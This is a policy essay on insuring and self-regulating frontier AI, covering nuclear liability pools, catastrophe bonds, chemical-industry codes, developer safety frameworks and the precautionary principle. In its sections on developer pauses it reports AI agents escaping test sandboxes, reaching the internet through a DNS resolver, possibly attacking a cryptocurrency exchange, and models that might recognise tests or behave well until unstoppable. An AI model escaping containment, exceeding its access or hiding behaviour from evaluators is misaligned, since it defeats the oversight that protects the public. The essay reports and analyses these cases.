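Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because it also covers a technology that changes quickly. Cyber insurers at first relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. The business is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk adequately on average, even if they misjudge individual customers. Trout argues that even crude pricing would help with AI, because a premium based only on a company's size and the scale of its deployment makes growth more expensive when the risk is high. However,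 such a premium gives a developer no reason to be more careful at a given size. Insurers also can't simply reuse their cyber requirements for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence to underwriters, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92 per cent of AI incidents.

Insurers sometimes understand a risk and decline to cover it, as many did with pandemics. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many insurers excluded viruses from their business policies. Wimbledon had bought pandemic cover and collected on it when Covid-19 forced the tennis tournament's cancellation in 2020, but most businesses had no such cover. Pandemic losses are hard to pool because almost every customer claims at once.

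Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited the cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend to uninsured builders, and the government had to share the risk. Its programme brought private insurers back but charges them nothing in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence that this makes them less careful than insurers in countries with comparable schemes.

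In two of these three cases, insurers withdrew after a disaster. Withdrawing is sensible for them, but it may remove the discipline they impose just when a society has learned that the danger is real.

### The nuclear precedent

American utilities in the 1950s did not want to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. From 1975 it gradually replaced the government's money with payments from the industry. The act now works in layers:

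1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which its operator buys from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, whichever plant had the accident. With about 95 reactors, this comes to nearly $16 billion.
3. Above the combined total of roughly $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not promise any amount.

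Operators must pay into the second layer only after an accident. They owe at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. The amount per reactor rises with inflation every five years, most recently in 2023. Congress has extended the act until 2065.

In return for the cap, operators give up most legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The system's largest test was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurers set up an office nearby within days and gave evacuated families money for expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no accident has required the second layer.

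The second layer is an unusual source of discipline because an operator whose reactor melts down owes no more to it than any other operator, and a careful plant's potential contribution is as large as a careless one's. It still gives every operator a strong interest in the safety of the others, and operators inspect each other's plants through an industry body. But federal regulators also license and inspect the plants, so the long improvement in plant safety cannot be credited to insurance alone.

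Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing to insure against damage above it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, then around $120 billion, or seven times the American fund. The yearly value of the subsidy per reactor is the yearly chance of such an accident multiplied by the uncovered damage. If that damage is $100 billion, the subsidy is worth $1 million at a chance of one in 100,000 and $100,000 at one in a million.

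Published estimates of the subsidy vary just as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules of 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. Defenders of the act add that a utility without a liability cap would go bankrupt after a major accident, and its victims might receive less than the industry's fund would pay them. This is a good argument for the shared fund, but not for excusing a utility that could afford to pay more.

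### Pricing a loss that has never happened

An insurer normally sets a price from past claims. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 14 per cent per developer per year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean record. The record is also consistent with an annual risk of one in 10,000 per developer. The fair premium for a $20 billion policy is $2.8 billion a year at the higher risk and $2 million at the lower.

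Trout replies that every new risk begins without a history, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because experts can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails. He notes that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. That is encouraging, but serious incidents are much more common than disasters that spread radiation over a city, and the insurers were liable only for the first layer of damage, so they never had to price the rest.

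Reactors also changed slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy. Trout regards this as the real difficulty with AI and wants insurers to keep testing models throughout the policy. Insurers would learn less from these tests if a model could recognise that it was being tested.

Solvency rules do not force insurers to prepare for the rarest disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and a company can meet that standard without preparing for a disaster it expects once in 1,000 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* still counts the standard as a reason to trust insurers with rare disasters.

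### The AI insurance market in 2026

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a think-tank report which found that most insurers' existing policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover it. American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to write clear exclusions.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general liability policies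 and policies covering professional mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes about what the exclusions cover, which are likely because so much office work involves AI in some way.

Specialist firms are filling part of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch all offer AI cover or help other insurers to price it. Their main customers are businesses that sell or use AI tools and worry about ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information. An insurer can handle many such claims if they are independent, but if thousands of its customers rely on the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

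Frontier AI developers have much greater difficulty getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one source said the amount was much lower. According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic warned in its filing that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

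That settlement is small by the standards of past disasters. The losses below come from Trout and from Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025).

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, 2025 | up to $0.3 billion |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | about $10 billion |
| All Price-Anderson cover for one accident | about $16 billion |
| Most cover any one company can buy | about $20 billion |
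| Insurers' losses from the attacks of September 2001 | $32.5 billion |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $125 billion |
| Covid-19, cost to the United States | about $16,000 billion |

If Amodei's botnet did $300 billion of damage, OpenAI's reported insurance would cover a thousandth of it. All American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of capital, which they also need for claims from fires, storms and car crashes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which designs an insurance system for AI agents, concludes that catastrophes need separate instruments, possibly including a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support.

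### Making developers pay for each other

Under the shared residual liability that Friedman proposes, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until its money ran out. The other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. The idea resembles Price-Anderson's second layer without the fixed cap. Friedman, a law student who developed it during a fellowship at LawAI, based it on the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's claims.

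Suppose there are five developers worth $1 trillion each, and one of them runs the 1 per cent annual risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Without sharing, only that company gains from halving the risk, and it gains $5 billion a year. With sharing, the other four would also lose everything in the disaster, so each of them gains $5 billion too. Together the five gain $25 billion, the full benefit to society. But the company that must take the precaution still gains only $5 billion, so the scheme depends on the others finding out about the danger and pressing or paying that company to act.

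Friedman expects the companies to negotiate safety agreements and would add an antitrust exemption to remove any legal doubt. Sacks opposes this kind of cooperation as a cartel. Without an agreement, sharing liability could make a race worse. In Tan's model, ordinary liability discourages a company from deploying first because it falls on that company alone. If the second company must also pay, waiting becomes less attractive.

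The proposed formula sets each developer's share by computing power and revenue, which measure how much a company does, so a developer could not lower its share by being more careful. Friedman's rule that the responsible company pays first limits moral hazard, but he would consider keeping an unusually valuable developer in business after a disaster, which would weaken the rule. The fund might also be much smaller than it looked, because the catastrophe that triggered it would probably destroy much of the value of every AI company.

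### A mutual insurer

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Benjamin Franklin founded one for fire in Philadelphia in 1752, when householders could not judge their own risk and did not bear the full cost of fires that spread. It encouraged building in brick, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company that employs Trout, so all three have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

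A mutual has an advantage over shared residual liability because it makes inspection somebody's job. Members would pay premiums before any disaster, and the premiums could depend on their behavior. Trout notes that American law already exempts insurance from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a competitor. If developers refused to form a mutual, he would have the government require catastrophe cover and push insurers into a joint company to provide it. He expects this to cost more than a mutual and to produce more hostile relations.

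Nuclear operators have a mutual that insures damage to their own property, but many of them were regional monopolies when they founded it and lost little by letting each other into their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show each other unreleased models. A mutual for AI developers would therefore need inspectors who could keep secrets from its owners. It would also have only a handful of members, too few to spread a large loss. If five developers each contributed $2 billion, the fund could pay for the damage from about one cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya. Its members would also write the standards that newcomers had to meet, which is what Sacks means by regulatory capture.

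### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, the investors would lose their money, which would pay for the damage. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would raise or lower the return that developer had to pay.

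In their example, investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and demand enough to cover that loss plus another four to six times as much, because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would then pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. In AI Frontiers, they suggest that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

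The incentive would be tiny at first. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better rating cut its rate from 14 to 10 per cent. That is about an hour's revenue for Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The price might be more useful as a public estimate of the danger. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because an AI disaster would hurt their shares at the same time, a problem that hurricane bonds don't have.

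### When nobody is left to claim

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so competition would push the premium for that cover towards zero however large the risk was. The premium would then give the developer no reason to reduce the risk.

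*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts that private insurers cannot cover extinction, but expects the measures that prevent smaller catastrophes to make extinction less likely too. This is plausible if both kinds of disaster begin the same way, for example with an AI system escaping from a test, but less so if a system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. The paper also mentions a proposal for the government to charge developers a premium for risks that nobody can insure. Since the government could not pay such a claim either, the premium would effectively be a tax on risk, and officials would have to estimate the risk to set it.

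Another approach is to transfer money earlier. Reti and Weil discuss triggers based on measurable events, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. The money could go into escrow at once and be paid out after a court had confirmed who was liable. Such triggers can still be slow. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds that would pay poor countries once an outbreak met set conditions, including a twelve-week wait. The bonds paid out about $196 million in the spring of 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

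An early trigger on a catastrophe bond would also take money from the investors rather than the developer, which would pay only later, when its next bond cost more. To deter the developer directly, the trigger would have to take the developer's own money, as Tan's deposit would, or lead to punitive damages for the near miss, as Weil proposes. Weil also wants insurance to be mandatory, but California, where several frontier developers are based, bars insurers from paying punitive damages for their customers, so its legislature would have to change that rule.

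All of these triggers depend on someone noticing the event, and OpenAI allegedly took days to notice the July escape. A developer that would forfeit billions by reporting an escape would have a strong reason to look less closely, unless an outsider had access to the same records.

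## Voluntary restraint and industry self-regulation

Companies sometimes take precautions that no court, insurer or agency has demanded. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training after its agents escaped from tests, and Anthropic delayed a new model and let outside evaluators into the company. If the public could count on this kind of restraint, compulsory rules would be less necessary. Two older industries, chemicals and nuclear power, have regulated themselves for much longer, with very different results.

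### Why companies hold back

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company therefore suffered for the mistakes of careless ones, so it had a reason to want them to improve.

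A bad reputation also invites stricter laws. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes that American trade associations impose on their members and found such codes only in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

Staff can also push a company towards caution, because a frontier developer depends on researchers who could easily work for a rival. According to Amodei, many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Amodei concedes that the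 method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that the influence does not justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

Some managers believe the danger is real. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among those who signed the employees' statement on pacing. But as Axios reported, the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone.

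### The free-rider problem

Suppose an industry has 20 equal companies, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost each company $100 million in lost trust and stricter rules. A company can spend $20 million on precautions that lower the chance of an accident at its own plants by 5 percentage points. On average this saves the industry $100 million, but the company that pays for it saves only $5 million.

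If all 20 companies took the precautions, each would spend $20 million and save $100 million, so they have good reason to sign an agreement. But each also has a reason to break it, which is known as the free-rider problem. A company that signs and quietly does nothing keeps its $20 million and loses only the $5 million of protection its own precautions would have given it, so it comes out $15 million ahead. Penalties can deter cheating only if someone inspects, and if inspectors catch one cheat in three, the penalty has to exceed $45 million to make cheating unprofitable.

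A very large company may take the precautions anyway. If it made up a quarter of the industry, it would bear $500 million of the $2 billion loss, so the precautions would save it $25 million and be worth their cost. This may be why companies such as DuPont supported self-regulation even though smaller competitors could free-ride on it.

Even if everyone kept the agreement, it would reflect only the companies' own $2 billion loss, not the harm to people living near the plant.

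### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. All members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they should be, so a company could have complied by using less office paper.

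Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, since it restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

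In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies. About 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

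Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies. They were also dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection, because membership made a poor performer look like everyone else and let it point to the codes after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

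The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they did not improve faster. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

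The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

They also point out that the companies were protecting a reputation, which a trade association can improve by advertising, without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch benefit only if they leave fish in the sea. The study could measure only routine emissions, because accidents like Bhopal, which had done much to prompt the programme, are too rare to show up in ten years of data.

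The association later made the programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says a federal report gave his research with Lenox some of the credit for improving Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

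### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had an even stronger reason to cooperate than the chemical companies had, because a second accident might have led the government to close every plant in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the operators hostages of each other.

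The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to inspect and grade each site. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting them.

INPO's strongest sanction comes from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals are very few, but the possibility of one gives operators a reason to listen to INPO's inspectors beforehand.

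Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank with inspectors but prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how the plant scored.

Most of the member utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio that spent six months retraining its operators lost no customers to one in Georgia. But a frontier AI developer that falls six months behind can lose customers, staff and investors.

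### What frontier developers promised

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise certain safeguards before training or releasing a model that has them. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether its models have those capabilities, and can change the framework.

Some frameworks allow a company's commitments to depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures it described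 might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

The exception makes sense for one company, because guarding its model prevents less harm if anyone can already use a rival's similar, unguarded model to write a computer worm. But if every developer has such an exception, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. One company's reckless release would justify a second in relaxing its rules, and a third could then cite both. The conditions in OpenAI's framework would slow this process if OpenAI applied them strictly to itself.

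Anthropic originally committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control the risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

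The argument may well be correct, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should say so openly. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the original commitment. Since then, the models had come much closer to the dangerous thresholds and competition had grown fiercer, so keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice.

Developers may still be willing to stop together. A Lawfare article on antitrust law quotes a market-leading developer's statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer requires nothing of the developer until someone can verify what the others are doing, but it would become valuable as soon as someone could.

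### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI tested its own framework in the summer of 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had two reasons to slow down: the July break-in at Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards.

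OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and expand monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI had written down a threshold in advance, and it slowed down when one of its models appeared to reach it, even though its competitors did not. This counts in favour of voluntary frameworks. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

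The pause was only partial. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but smaller training and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to stop and what to fix. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company did not answer a question about when the slowdown had begun.

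Anthropic saw no need to follow, saying its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the July break-in had happened to it.

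OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account within a week and stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap. By then it had also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

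Sending questions to a chatbot did little harm, and OpenAI disclosed it quickly. But the episode shows that a company can sincerely try to contain its models and misjudge whether it has succeeded. Outsiders may notice what the company misses. The research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI's account of the chatbot incident did not cover this possible attempt.

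In October OpenAI described a stricter system, in which models train in an offline copy of the world. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences, after again deciding for itself that they were sufficient.

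### Amodei's pacing plan

Amodei's September 2026 plan is meant to solve this problem of companies judging themselves. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

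1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
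3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while recognising how hard compliance would be to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar measures to the whole industry. The White House and China had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, a small start on the third step.

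Amodei announced two more voluntary measures on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks to allow more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

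### The antitrust question

The second step of the plan could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train larger models for a year, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output.

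Safety would be a weak defence if an agreement among competitors to restrict a risky technology were challenged under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that engineers who competed on price might design dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that the law assumes competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress.

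Less ambitious cooperation between companies, such as sharing how an agent escaped from a test, carries less antitrust risk because it does not limit what anyone sells. Even so, an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages frontier developers from working together on safety. Another Lawfare article proposes that Congress create safe harbours, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would only partly reassure companies, because it does not bind the courts, and states and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust suits.

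Sacks's objection that a waiver would create a cartel is worth taking seriously, because a slower pace would save the leading companies some of the enormous sums they spend on new models and keep their existing models profitable for longer. But he also told those companies to make a pact among themselves against superintelligence, and they might need the waiver to do so, since without it each can safely decide only for itself.

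A narrow antitrust exemption could reduce the danger of a cartel. It might cover incident reports, security methods and safety tests but exclude prices, customers and release dates. Excluding release dates would also rule out the agreement on pace that Amodei wants most. A government could avoid this problem by limiting the pace itself, since companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other.

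### How much one company can do

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

The delay benefits everyone else much less. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland estimates that the 60 to 90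 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They also measure only delay, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment. If the extra work stopped a hostile state from stealing the model, it could be worth far more than a few days of delay. Still, the estimates show the free-rider problem, because Anthropic may give up half of its lead while the world gains less than a week of delay.

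Lifland welcomes the measures but considers them far too small. He expects that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends on how long alignment will take. If one or two years would be enough, American companies might just be able to slow down for that long without losing the country's lead.

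A promise by one company does not bind its rivals, and it may not bind the company itself for long. Anthropic could end its 14-day experiment at any time, just as it withdrew its pause commitment in February. Its new shareholders may press it to end the experiment if a competitor pulls ahead, although the founders' voting control would let them refuse.

The embedded evaluators are the most promising part of the plan because they make broken commitments easier to detect. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know what is happening inside a company but have no stake in its success. Evaluators with an employee's access could be well informed, but their independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

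The evaluators' main sanction for now is publicity, which works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety. Anthropic cares about its reputation and volunteered to be evaluated. A developer less interested in safety could refuse to admit evaluators, just as the dirtiest chemical plant could stay out of Responsible Care. INPO's inspectors could turn to an agency with the power to close a reactor, and Amodei wants legislation that would give the government a similar power over frontier models.

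## The precautionary principle as a rule for decisions

A government with the power to stop a frontier model would have to decide when to do so, usually before anyone could prove the model was dangerous. The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for such decisions. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) traces it to German environmental policy in the 1970s and notes that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. These versions differ so much that a person can sensibly accept one and reject another.

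### Three versions

The mildest version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this version, regulators need not wait for proof before acting, but how much to spend on reducing a given risk remains open. Sacks could accept it and still oppose an approval regime by arguing that testing every frontier model would cost more than it was worth.

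A stricter version puts the burden of proof on the innovator. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists adopted it in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. *Regulating AI* (2026) raises it as an alternative for AI, after finding that policy reports from American states mostly treated the technology as unavoidable and covered only how to manage its harms. How strict this version is depends on the standard of proof. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause set the standard at safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It is hard to see how a developer could meet that standard for a model that millions of people can use in ways nobody has tested.

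Under the worst-case version, which decision theorists call maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify such reasoning. One is that people who cannot put precise probabilities on the outcomes should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when people know the odds. The difference matters for AI because better evidence about the odds would gradually remove the first reason for caution but not the second.

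### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify regulation. He objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require proof that a choice is harmless. He argues that no choice can meet that standard, including doing nothing, so these versions forbid every option. A country that bans nuclear plants as unproven may burn more coal, which also kills people. Releasing an AI model may help a criminal, but withholding it may delay a cure or leave programmers without a tool for finding security flaws.

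He thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the illness it would have cured. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. They may also focus on a terrible outcome without considering how likely it is, or forget that a regulation has side effects.

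These habits can also make people too relaxed about AI, since a disaster that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind. The objection is weaker when the possible harms differ greatly in size. If delaying a model might kill thousands of people and releasing it might kill eight billion, a rule that covers only catastrophes would forbid the release and allow the delay. But if delay could also be catastrophic, for example by letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, the rule would forbid both options and give no way to choose between that danger and the danger of losing control of AI.

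### Precaution for catastrophes only

Sunstein later proposed a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Under it, regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case when they cannot judge its probability reliably. They should still choose the cheapest measures that work and check whether those measures create other serious dangers. This is a considerable concession from a critic of precaution, and it would justify much of what Amodei wants if the botnet he describes is a realistic danger.

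The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different approach in 2006. He argued that it is reasonable to avoid the worst case when four conditions hold, three of which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
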